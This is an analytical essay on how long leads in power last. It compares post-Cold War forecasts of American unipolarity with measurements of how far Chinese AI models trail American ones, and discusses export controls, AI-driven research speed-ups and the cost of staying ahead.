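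In 2000, Waltz repeated the argument without a date in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*. He called unipolarity the "least durable" arrangement of power because dominant states weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad, and because other states worry about what an unchecked power will do and try to offset it, as the theory of balancing holds. He said his theory could predict that a new balance would form but not when. He expected a longer wait than after earlier great wars, because those had left enough strong states to form a new balance quickly and the Cold War had not.

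This version is hard to score because it sets no date by which it could be proved wrong. But Waltz also made specific forecasts about particular countries. He thought China could grow at 7 to 9 percent a year for another decade or more, and would become a great power without trying very hard if it stayed united and competently governed. China grew faster than that, at about 10 percent a year in the 2000s. He also thought that Japan was then closer to great-power status than China, and that its reluctance to build nuclear weapons would fade as memories of the war did. Twenty-six years later, Japan still has no nuclear weapons, and its economy has fallen far behind China's.

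Waltz's warning that the effort to keep the world unipolar would exceed American resources "in the not very long run" soon looked prescient. Within three years American forces were in Afghanistan and Iraq. Those wars were very expensive, but they did not end the American lead in output or military spending. Waltz was right that the United States would be tempted to overcommit, but too pessimistic about how quickly doing so would ruin the country.

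### Layne: 2000 to 2010, then 2012

Christopher Layne gave the most precise date, arguing in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993) that unipolarity was an interlude that would give way to multipolarity between 2000 and 2010. The American government was then hoping to persuade Japan and Germany that they were better off inside an American-led system than as great powers themselves, but Layne expected this to fail. Economies grow at different rates, so some states become able to challenge the leader, and he thought fear of the leader's power would push them to do so.

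The forecast did not come true on time. In 2010, China's output was 40 percent of America's and its net power about 4 percent, and Japan and Germany were still American allies. Looking back in 2006, Layne gave three reasons for the error. He and Waltz had not seen that middling powers would have reasons to side with the United States as well as to resist it. They had overlooked serious domestic problems in all the likely challengers (Russia, China, Germany and Japan). They had also not understood that it is harder to offset a state that already dominates than one that is still trying to.

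Layne nevertheless kept the theory and suggested that China's rise might be gradually confirming it. In 2012, after the financial crisis, he declared in *This Time It's Real* that the unipolar era was over, citing China's growth and the American government's debts.

The second forecast has proved more accurate than the first, but its title claimed more than has happened. China's output rose from 40 percent of American output in 2010 to about 75 percent in 2021, but has since fallen to 64 percent, partly because of inflation in the United States and a weaker Chinese currency. The American share of world output is larger than it was when he wrote. Many others made similar claims at the time. Brooks and Wohlforth described commentators after 2008 as generally agreeing that unipolarity was ending, had ended or would soon end.

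### Wohlforth: many decades

By the late 1990s, the forecasts of a quick end to American primacy looked bad. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, recalled that Russia's decline had accelerated and Japan had stagnated in the decade after Krauthammer's essay. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, concluded, contrary to Waltz and Layne, that unipolarity was both durable and peaceful. In Layne's summary, Wohlforth's central argument was that the cost of offsetting a state becomes prohibitive once its power passes a certain concentration, and that the United States had passed that point. Wohlforth thought the main danger was that Americans would stop taking part in world affairs.

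He wrote, in a passage quoted in *Unrest Assured*, that for "many decades" nobody was likely to be able to take on the United States "in any of the underlying elements of power". After twenty-seven years, no state has matched the United States overall, as he predicted, but his prediction that none would match it in any single element failed within about fifteen to twenty years. China has a larger economy than the United States when measured at local prices, and by its own statistics it accounted for about 30 percent of the world's manufacturing in 2021.

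Wohlforth has since given up the stronger claim. In 2023 he and Brooks conceded that one could no longer "pick any metric" to show the American lead and had to choose the right ones. His worry that the United States might withdraw from the world also seems to have been misplaced. It did not withdraw in the 2000s, and much of its trouble came from the wars it chose to fight.

None of the four got everything right. Krauthammer best predicted how long American primacy would last, Waltz saw in 2000 that the great change would come in Asia, and Wohlforth was right that the United States would have no overall equal for a long time. But all four focused on when other states would catch up, and said less about what would change while China was still behind.

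### Has unipolarity ended?

Brooks and Wohlforth say that American primacy has not ended. A multipolar world would need at least three roughly matched states at the top, and no other country is near the United States and China. They also deny that the world is bipolar, because they think output and military budgets are outdated measures of power. Among the world's 2,000 largest companies, American firms take the largest share of profits in 74 percent of industries and Chinese firms in 11 percent. In high technology, the American share of profits is 53 percent and the Chinese share 6 percent. Foreigners paid the United States $125 billion for the use of its intellectual property in 2021 and paid China less than $12 billion. Brooks and Wohlforth call this "partial unipolarity", in contrast to the "total unipolarity" of the 1990s.

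Profit is a questionable measure of the capacity to fight a long war. If an American company designs a product and Chinese workers make it, most of the profit may count as American, but the factory is in China. Brooks and Wohlforth's comparison with the Soviet Union is a better argument. Moscow spent more than 10 percent of its output on defence throughout the Cold War and could quickly copy the simpler weapons of that time. China has long spent about 2 percent, and modern weapons are much harder to copy. But China's low spending also leaves it a lot of room to spend more.

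Mohan (2026), in *The Multipolar Delusion*, reaches the same conclusion using a stricter test. To count as a pole, a country must be able to send its armed forces anywhere, stay ahead in technology and industry, lead alliances, shape international norms, provide public goods and absorb shocks to the whole system. China fails because it has few foreign bases and allies and because tight capital controls keep its currency from being widely used abroad. Mohan thinks the United States has been the only country to pass for thirty-five years. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *The Myth of the Multipolar World* (2026) argues more crudely that none of the new powers Paul Kennedy and Henry Kissinger foresaw has arrived. That is fair about Japan, Europe and Russia. But the article also says China's economy has slowed to "stagnation", although official figures put growth at about 5 percent in 2024.

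The political scientist Joshua Shifrinson thinks such tests are far too strict. In *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), an exchange with Brooks and Wohlforth in *Foreign Affairs*, he defines a pole as a state strong enough to influence the decisions of other leading states in peacetime and to make a good showing against them in war. Historians count Austria-Hungary in 1914 and the Soviet Union in the Cold War as great powers, although both were much weaker than the strongest state. China can meet this standard without the best technology if it has enough equipment of adequate quality, and American officials already say that they can no longer meet their commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at once. On this definition, China is clearly a pole, and India and Japan may be.

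Brooks and Wohlforth reply that by Shifrinson's test no period would count as unipolar. Russia and China could have made a decent showing against an American attack even in the 1990s, and in 1999 the political scientist Samuel Huntington told American officials to stop acting as if the world were unipolar. By the same test, even Ukraine might qualify as a pole today. If nearly every period counts as multipolar, multipolarity cannot explain why periods differ.

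Mohan's test, by contrast, is too strict. The Soviet Union would have trouble passing it, because it never led the world in industry and provided few public goods outside its own bloc. The Cold War would then count as unipolar, which hardly anyone believes. A useful definition has to count the Soviet Union as a pole without counting every state that could put up a fight. By that standard China has a strong claim, since its economy is closer in size to the American one than the Soviet economy was. Brooks and Wohlforth can still answer that the Soviet army was stationed in the middle of Europe and was a match for the American one, whereas China's forces are not dominant anywhere outside their own region.

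Others in the exchange dispute which powers should count. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former State Department official, wants to include the European Union, whose output in 2023 was $17.8 trillion by International Monetary Fund figures, against China's $19.4 trillion. Its members spent about $214 billion on defence in 2021, in the same range as China. Brooks and Wohlforth answer that its governments cannot act together quickly or reliably enough. Bilahari Kausikan, formerly the senior civil servant in Singapore's foreign ministry, goes further, saying that polarity depends on how freely states believe they can choose. In his view, countries now form different groups for different issues, and no single state directs them. This may well be true, but it describes influence, and Kausikan accepts that the United States has no peer in military and economic strength.

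So the four positions mostly agree about the facts. If a pole is a state with the military capacity to act worldwide, there is one. If it is a state that could fight a great war against the United States on reasonable terms in its own region, there are at least two, which matches the title of Toft's *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*. The Stimson Center's *An American Strategy for a Multipolar World* urges the United States to embrace a world of several poles, which requires an even looser standard. Even Brooks and Wohlforth, the chief defenders of unipolarity, called the concept "totally inadequate" in an earlier article for tracking how the American position had changed since 1991. They put China in a class of its own, below the one superpower and above everyone else.

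This last description fits the figures better than calling the world unipolar, bipolar or multipolar. The United States is first and China is a clear second, but the size of the gap depends on what they might fight about.

### Losing position and losing freedom to act

A state loses its position when another state matches or passes it. It can lose freedom to act much earlier, when other states become able to punish or block its choices. In March 1996, when China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan, President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, and China had no good way to threaten them. Brooks and Wohlforth say that China was then too weak for anyone to worry about an invasion, and that the worry now is a real change. The United States still has many more carriers than China, but sending two of them close to the Chinese coast would be far riskier today than it was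 in 1996.

American policy after the Cold War depended on more than staying first. Layne points out that the National Security Strategy of 2002 aimed to leave other states no hope of "surpassing, or equaling" American power. China's output was about 13 percent of America's when the White House published the strategy, and 40 percent eight years later. China could frustrate the policy without equaling the United States overall, because a much smaller gain was enough to change what American leaders could safely do near China.

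Brooks and Wohlforth accept the distinction in substance and agree with Shifrinson that the United States faces tougher constraints than in the 1990s and 2000s. Russia and China hardly challenged the existing order then, and now they are willing to test it. But Brooks and Wohlforth argue that even if things went very badly, Russia might take a fifth of Ukraine and China might acquire Taiwan, which would be tragic but would not transform either country's global position. That may be right by the standard of the Cold War, but China's acquisition of Taiwan would still matter greatly to Taiwan and to an American government that had promised to prevent it.

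The loss of freedom of action has also been uneven. Mohan shows how much the United States could still do in 2025 and early 2026. When President Trump imposed tariffs on most of the world, the European Union accepted them with little protest, and Japan and South Korea agreed to invest $550 billion and $300 billion in the United States. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and neither China nor Russia could do anything about it. Only China retaliated against the tariffs, by restricting exports of rare-earth elements, which American manufacturers need for many advanced components. Washington responded by negotiating with China.

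Mohan concluded in February 2026 that the main limits on American power were domestic, though he allowed that a foreign quagmire could also restrain it. Eleven days after his essay appeared, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. *The Unipolar Delusion* (Gvalia and Lebanidze, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces badly damaged Iran's air defences and missile forces, but that Iran used missiles, drones and mines to close the Strait of Hormuz, which reopened only after an agreement in June. It also reports that, to sustain the war, the United States moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf and used up cruise missiles meant for the Pacific.

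Gvalia and Lebanidze take this as evidence that the world is no longer unipolar. It is weaker evidence than they suggest, since the United States also failed to get its way in Iraq and Afghanistan when nearly everyone agreed that it was the only pole. The movement of weapons from Korea is stronger evidence. In the 1990s the United States could fight a regional war safely because it had no rival to exploit the opening elsewhere. Now a war with a middling power uses up weapons that the United States might need against China.

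The early predictions of collapse were wrong, and so was the official confidence that the margin would hold. The United States kept its position for at least three decades, longer than Waltz and Layne expected in 1993. Its ability to act almost anywhere at little risk lasted perhaps half that time, at least in China's neighbourhood. This loss was not visible in the American share of world output, which barely changed, or in the country's rank in military spending, which did not change at all. A government could likewise miss a shrinking lead in AI if it looked only at whether it was still ahead.

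## How long a lead in AI lasts

Changes in a country's share of world output take years to show. Changes in AI show sooner, because developers release new models every few weeks and independent testers score them within days. Anyone can use these scores to estimate the model gap, the number of months by which one group's best models trail another's. Estimates since January 2025 range from about two months to ten. The gap has changed in that time, but much of the spread comes from how people measure it.

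### Measured gaps

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek startled investors with cheap and capable models. Amodei responded by comparing training dates. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before his response and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December, yet Sonnet still did better on many tests. He concluded that V3 came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, but an independent calculation, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a similar answer. It uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and estimates that V3 was 9.8 months behind at its release. It finds gaps of only two to three and a half months for later open-weight models.

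Raschka's figure of about three months for December 2026 comes from release dates. Raschka takes an open-weight model and counts back to the first day the public could use a proprietary model with an equal or higher score. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. A gap measured this way grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops.

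By the same method, DeepSeek's R1, released a month after V3, was only 130 days behind. Part of the difference between the two models' lags is real, because R1 used reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason step by step, which was new at the time. Amodei explained that a company could then get huge gains by spending $1 million on this training instead of $100,000. Several companies could therefore briefly produce similar models. A new method seems to let followers narrow the gap, because the leader's experience with the old one matters less.

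The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it measured how long it had been since the frontier was last at the level of the best open-weight model to date. The average was four months. But Epoch AI treats two models as level if the newer one comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of repeated statistical samples. If the newer model had to have the higher score, the average gap would be six months.

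The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a version of the same index limited to hacking and related skills. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on it, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as high as the frontier had six to seven months earlier. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, that summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on 70 short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

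The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. It judged that the model was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two findings are compatible because hacking ability can improve a lot in four months. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and GLM-5.2 matched neither of them.

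| Source | Period | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2025 | Training dates of DeepSeek-V3 and similar American models | 7 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Scores on many benchmarks, averaged over each day | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| AISI | Summer 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
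| Raschka | December 2026 | Public release dates of models with equal scores | About 3 months |

The figures in the last column aren't comparable enough to show a trend. Amodei used training dates, while Raschka used release dates, and two of the rows cover only hacking. The tests also differ in whether developers can see the questions in advance, and companies can tune a model to a test they can see. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models himself, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that he would sooner bet that the Artificial Analysis index is "a bit unrepresentative of the true frontier" than believe that open models had come closer than ever.

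Most of these estimates compare open-weight models with proprietary ones, so they compare China with the United States only indirectly. This made little difference in the spring of 2026. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's proprietary Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2, slightly below Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, while OpenAI's best model scored 159.4. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, the gap between open-weight and proprietary models would no longer be a good measure of the gap between China and the United States.

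Unreleased models are a bigger problem. Epoch AI warns that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, so the true gap may be larger than its estimate. In July 2026, OpenAI was running experiments on its Astra models, which it had not yet deployed. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, but American companies have far more chips for training models they do not sell.

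Trend lines have been poor predictors of how long a lead lasts. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a line through two years of shrinking gaps on the Artificial Analysis index and projected, partly as a joke, that the gap would reach zero on about 3 December 2026. Raschka found a gap of 93 days at that time. Taken together, the figures suggest that the best Chinese models trail the best published American ones by three to seven months, and the best private ones by an unknown number of additional months.

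### How a lead shrinks

A follower does not have to repeat all of the leader's work. Companies publish some of their methods, and rivals can learn even from a finished product that the thing is possible and skip some of the failed experiments. Leaders also learn from followers. Amodei credited DeepSeek with real innovations in engineering efficiency and expected both American and Chinese companies to adopt them soon.

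Researchers also spread ideas when they change employers or go home, taking knowledge that no export licence covers. Segal notes that the United States attracts the most talented AI researchers but that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier ones. Ideas also spread through theft. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres while secretly working with companies in China. A thief who copied a trained model would close the gap at once, at least until the leader trained its next one.

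A follower can distill a stronger model without stealing it, by training its own model on the stronger one's answers. It pays for the queries and the training but avoids much of the cost of finding out what good answers look like. The copy is usually somewhat weaker than the original, and the follower can't start until it has access to the original. Distillation can therefore cut a gap to a few months, but a company that relied on it alone would never take the lead. The leader can block distillation by keeping its best model private, but it would then lose the income from selling it.

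Training also gets cheaper every year. In early 2025 Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), DeepSeek's report that it had trained V3 for just $5.6 million challenged assumptions about what frontier AI required and sent technology shares plunging. Amodei thought this cost was on the normal trend at best, because V3 was somewhat worse than American models developed a year earlier and so should have cost about an eighth as much.

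His figure can be used to estimate roughly how long a follower with fewer chips should take to match the leader's present model. Suppose the leader has c times the follower's computing power, and each uses the same share of it to train its best model. The follower can train the leader's present model once the cost of doing so has fallen by a factor of c, which takes 12 × log c ÷ log 4 months. Amodei estimated that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, which gives a gap of 6 to 9.5 months, very close to the one he observed.

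By 2026 the formula no longer fits. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China, which by the formula should put Chinese models about 19 months behind. The gap between published models is three to seven months. Chinese companies must be getting a lot from distillation and borrowed ideas. They also benefit because several American companies split the American chips and use many of them to serve customers.

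### Chips and export controls

The obvious way to lengthen a lead is to get more chips than the other side. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* for November that 72 percent of the world's computing power since 2022 has been installed in the United States and about 10 percent in China. They also report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months, or growing about two and a half times a year. At that rate, roughly 60 percent of existing capacity is less than a year old. A country that cannot buy new chips would therefore fall behind quickly, but it could recover almost as quickly if it regained access.

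Under the formula, every doubling of the leader's advantage in computing power adds six months to the gap. Goujon and Reynolds expected that strict enforcement of export controls in 2027 would double the advantage from six times to twelve, which would lengthen the predicted gap from about 15 months to 21. A six-month gain would matter to a company trying to stay ahead of its competitors, but it is small compared with the decades that a decisive advantage seems to require.

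The effect of the export controls, which began in October 2022, is hard to find in the measurements so far. Epoch AI found an average gap of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months for early 2026. Amodei expected the difference in computing power to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres, but the gap between published models has widened only slightly, if at all. Supporters of the controls can reply that the gap would have vanished without them, which can't be tested directly.

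The controls have also never been tight. Amodei listed the chips reportedly in DeepSeek's stock of 50,000: H800s, which were legal to export until October 2023; H20s, which were still legal to export when he wrote; and H100s, which must have been smuggled if the company had them. He argued that smuggling could never supply the millions of chips needed for the most powerful AI, because a hundred billion dollars of trade, unlike a billion, is hard to hide. That still seems right, but in 2026 Chinese companies hardly needed smugglers because American officials approved so many sales. The tighter rules of November 2026 are too recent to have affected any model now on sale.

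### AI that improves AI

Chips and cheaper training change a lead gradually. Recursive self-improvement could change it suddenly, and it gives the best reason to think that AI differs from the leads that went before. A stealth bomber does not help to design the next stealth bomber, but an AI model can help to build its successor. The argument that this makes a lead durable has five premises:

1. AI will be able to do most of the work of AI research.
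2. Having much more research work done will make progress much faster, and nothing else, such as a shortage of chips, will hold it back.
3. Improvements will not get harder to find faster than better AI helps to find them.
4. The leader will be able to keep its discoveries and best models to itself.
5. Rivals will not get the same acceleration in time to matter.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, did 3.1 workdays of work in the company's research organisation for every workday a person did. Until June, the agents had done less work than the people. OpenAI also said it now had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

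People still decided what to work on and how to interpret the results. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI reported in November that by October agents were finishing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of the complex coding tasks for running finished models.

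Epoch AI also tested whether models could replace its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* for October, report that six models attempted 11 tasks from the group's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and that the answer was "not yet". This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's, since Epoch AI studies AI and does not build it. It would be rash to rely on present failures anyway, since the success rate at OpenAI doubled in seven months.

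The claim that more research work means much faster progress is less well supported. OpenAI says that overall progress will probably lag behind the company's measures of activity, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will become bottlenecks. If a tenth of the work still goes at the old speed, research as a whole can never go more than ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. OpenAI also says that computing power may become a tighter limit as other limits fall away.

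One episode suggests that chips are already scarce. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for safety reasons, and the computing power used for one kind of training on those models fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers moved other models onto the idle chips, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall, so they evidently had experiments waiting. Large numbers of automated researchers would have many more experiments waiting and would need chips to run them.

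There is little evidence on whether improvements are getting harder to find. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted, and Amodei said in September that progress had sped up drastically since the summer. If the field were running out of ideas, one would expect progress to slow. But companies were also spending more money and using more chips, so it is unclear how much AI itself contributed to the speedup.

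A company can keep its discoveries secret, but doing so means giving up revenue, because selling access to its best model also lets rivals learn from it. This could change if AI research became valuable enough that a company preferred to keep its best model for its own use. Rivals could then no longer use distillation (training their own models on its outputs), and outsiders would not know how far ahead the company was.

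The last premise, about rivals, is the easiest to take for granted. If a follower goes through the same stages as the leader three months later, its research also speeds up three months later, and the lead stays at three months. But the leader can achieve far more in three months than before, so recursive improvement could still make its advantage in capability enormous.

To lengthen its lead, the leader would have to pass through each stage faster than the follower later does. Having more chips would help, especially if automated researchers are limited mainly by the number of chips that run them. But the follower could copy whatever leaks out and skip some of the work. In the published models, these two effects have roughly cancelled out over the past two years, while American companies have held most of the world's chips and AI has done a growing share of the research.

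### What a few months are worth

If a country is L months ahead and AI makes its research run k times faster than normal, its lead equals L × k months of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner says the coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 had a technological edge of 20 to 30 years, or 240 to 360 months. A six-month lead would match the lower figure only if research ran 40 times faster than normal, and a three-month lead only if it ran 80 times faster.

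| Lead | Speed-up needed to match 20 years | Speed-up needed to match 30 years | What the lead is worth at ten times normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80 | 120 | 2.5 years |
| 6 months | 40 | 60 | 5 years |
| 12 months | 20 | 30 | 10 years |
| 24 months | 10 | 15 | 20 years |

If AI speeds up progress roughly tenfold, as Aschenbrenner expects, the present gap in published models would amount to two and a half to six years of progress at today's pace. That would matter in a war, but it falls far short of the advantage the United States had over Iraq in 1991. A country would need a lead of something like 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic hopes for by 2028, before that comparison became plausible.

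A 40-fold speed-up is also hard to achieve, because no more than 2.5 percent of the work can still go at the old speed. For an 80-fold speed-up, the limit is 1.25 percent. OpenAI's researchers are far from either limit, since they still intervene in most of the longer tasks.

These figures cover only research. The F-117 stealth aircraft that bombed Baghdad in January 1991 had first flown in 1981, and in the years between, the air force bought dozens of them, trained the crews and worked out how to use them. Suppose research takes half the time needed to turn an idea into a working force, and testing, building and training take the other half. If AI makes research 80 times faster but only doubles the speed of the rest, the whole process runs about four times faster, and a three-month lead is worth one year of ordinary progress instead of twenty. Even if testing, building and training went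 five times faster, the lead would be worth a little over two years.

Aschenbrenner's robot factories might eventually speed up manufacturing as much as research. But they need sites, machine tools, metals and electricity, and existing industry has to build the first ones. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026) writes that AI will profoundly reorder military power, but that much will depend on whether the United States and Europe can reverse the severe decline of their defence and industrial sectors. China has the larger industrial base, so a lead in research may be worth more to China than to the United States.

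Software is the exception, because a program for breaking into computers needs no factory and can be used the day it works. The L × k calculation then applies with few deductions, so at ten times normal speed a six-month lead in hacking would be worth five years. But a country six months behind is hardly defenceless. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

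### Paying to stay ahead

Leaders also have to keep spending to stay ahead, and they spend more than followers do. AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 per attempt with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the weaker Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) describes China as an aggressive "fast follower" whose laboratories trail by only months at a fraction of the cost. He thinks neither country is likely to gain a lasting lead.

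In an October 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay centred on cost, the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt suggest that the decisive question may be which country can finance the race, not which reaches AGI first. They call the United States and China AI empires, and argue that empires more often exhaust themselves defending what they have than fall to challengers.

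Their best example is HMS *Dreadnought*, the battleship that Britain launched in 1906. It was so much better than earlier battleships that it made them all obsolete, including Britain's own, so rivals such as Germany could start again almost level. Britain roughly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as a new government was committing money to old-age pensions. But the example supports the point about cost better than the point about decline. Britain still had more of the new battleships than Germany when war came in 1914, so a country can keep a lead in such a race if it is willing to pay for it.

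The United States has the best chips and models, but its electricity grid is ageing and it is short of some minerals. China has plenty of electricity and factories but lacks the most advanced chips. American companies raise money on the capital markets, while Chinese companies rely more on state banks and debt. The essay argues that a great power can have any two of technological leadership, global military commitments and generous welfare, but will struggle to have all three. In 2024 the American government paid about $881 billion in interest on its debt, slightly more than the $874 billion it spent on defence.

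The economist Andrew Watt objects to this use of debt. He accepts that American finances are concerning, but says that debts in a country's own currency are not a crushing burden on the government that issues it. He wants to separate financial questions from questions about real resources, such as whether to build weapons or consumer goods. He is right that Washington can always find the dollars to pay its creditors, but the trilemma does not depend on the risk of default. Interest payments, aircraft carriers and pensions all compete for the same taxes, and voters notice, as Krauthammer warned in 1990. The tightest limits also seem to be on real resources such as electricity, which Washington can't produce by printing dollars.

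Most of the money in the American AI race has so far come from private investors, who can withdraw, whereas Congress voted each year for the Pentagon budget that supported American primacy after 1991. Engelsberg Ideas' *The AI trade is too big not to fail* (2026) puts investment in American AI at more than $3.1 trillion, about a tenth of a year's national output, with much of it borrowed against revenues that companies have yet to prove they can earn. The United States might lose a good part of its lead in a financial panic, even without a Chinese breakthrough. However, a company that could show that its AI was doing useful research would have little trouble raising more money.

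### Two AI powers

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, expects neither the United States nor China to win. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he criticises the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with one finish line. He sees several contests at once: to build the most advanced models, to control computing infrastructure, to spread one's technology and standards abroad, and to put AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. He judges that the United States is clearly ahead in the best models, though by a narrowing margin. He puts it far ahead in computing power, with about 70 percent of the world total against China's 10 percent.

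Kahl thinks the best American and Chinese models already differ very little for many everyday purposes, such as translation, routine coding and customer service. American companies could therefore keep the market for the most advanced services, while Chinese companies supply much of the world with cheaper, slightly weaker AI and lead in putting AI into machines. Kahl calls this outcome "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity" and thinks President Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, made it more likely.

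Events in the year since he wrote have mostly supported his view. The gap in published models is still a matter of months, and the United States still has several times as much computing power. The history of the atomic bomb also gives his view some support. Drexel recalls that many of its developers expected it to give the United States a lasting advantage, but the monopoly ended after four years.

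But Drexel and Kahl both wrote before OpenAI published its figures in September 2026, and Drexel relied partly on researchers' growing doubts that AI would rapidly improve itself. Those figures, and Amodei's warning the same month, have made the doubts harder to sustain. Fully automated research would be the most serious threat to Kahl's forecast, because the contests he treats as separate might merge. A country whose AI could do any kind of research would soon have better designs for robots and weapons as well as better models. Its rival would still have more factories and would get similar AI some months later. Kahl would be wrong only if those months were enough for the leading country to gain a decisive advantage.

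The two leading powers could have a durable lead over everyone else even if neither has one over the other. Segal thinks that if advanced AI keeps needing huge amounts of energy, chips and capital, and learns to improve itself rapidly, middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union will never catch up. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt agree that a country below a certain minimum of energy, capital and computing power cannot compete.

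## How other states responded to American primacy

A lead can shrink because followers learn from the leader or because other states try to offset it. Waltz and Layne forecast a short unipolar era largely because they expected other states to resist the strongest one. For more than a decade after 1991, hardly any state used arms or alliances to do this. China and Russia later did, though mostly separately.

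### Kinds of balancing

Political scientists call this resistance "balancing." *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2005) summarizes the theory that states, having no higher authority to protect them, try to check any dangerous concentration of power. A state can balance internally by building up its own strength, for example by buying submarines, or externally by joining an alliance, as Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia did against Napoleon.

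Some scholars distinguish soft balancing from hard balancing, which relies on arms and alliances. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, used the term "soft balancing" for attempts to delay and frustrate American policies through international institutions, economic pressure and diplomacy, without directly challenging American military strength. A typical example is threatening a veto at the United Nations.

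Scholars also disagree about what provokes balancing. Waltz held that a state's power alone is enough, because other states can't be sure how it will use that power. This implies that the United States would provoke resistance after 1991 whatever it did. Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats more than against power. A state looks threatening if it is strong, close, equipped to attack and apparently inclined to do so. On this view, a distant and fairly restrained superpower might provoke very little resistance, and its own conduct would partly determine how much.

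### Why no alliance formed

The traditional expectation, as the German commentator Josef Joffe put it, is that numbers two, three and four "will gang up on" number one. Brooks and Wohlforth, who quoted Joffe in 2002, thought this would not happen to the United States, mainly because its lead was so large. The United States was about to spend more on defence in 2003 than the next 15 to 20 countries combined, and this took only 3.5 percent of its output. Even an alliance of every other large military power would have started well behind, and several of those powers, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, were American allies.

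Geography also made it harder to balance American power. The United States has oceans on two sides and weaker, friendly neighbours on the others, while China, Russia, Japan and Germany are much closer to one another. If one of them had tried to build forces large enough to offset the United States, it would have frightened its neighbours long before it worried Washington, and they would probably have armed against it.

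A coalition would also have had to agree on who paid and who commanded, while the United States could decide alone. Each member would have been tempted to leave the expense to the others, since all would benefit from a weaker United States whether they had paid or not. The United States would have been watching as they organized, and could have rewarded or punished them one at a time.

Brooks and Wohlforth also argued that people had misread the history. The Habsburgs, Napoleon and the Soviet Union were still trying to become dominant when other states combined against them. They were in the middle of Europe or Eurasia, and their main strength was the ability to seize territory. The United States was already dominant. Brooks and Wohlforth found several cases in which a coalition stopped a state from becoming dominant, but none in which a coalition brought down a state that already was. On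 their reading, balancing theory predicts resistance to a state seeking dominance but predicts little about the response to one that has it.

The lack of any precedent for a coalition against such a dominant power is weak evidence, though, because Brooks and Wohlforth themselves said that no earlier system of sovereign states had contained one. Their point about cost is more persuasive, but it applies to a global contest. A state could accept that it would never match the United States globally and still try to keep American forces away from its own coast.

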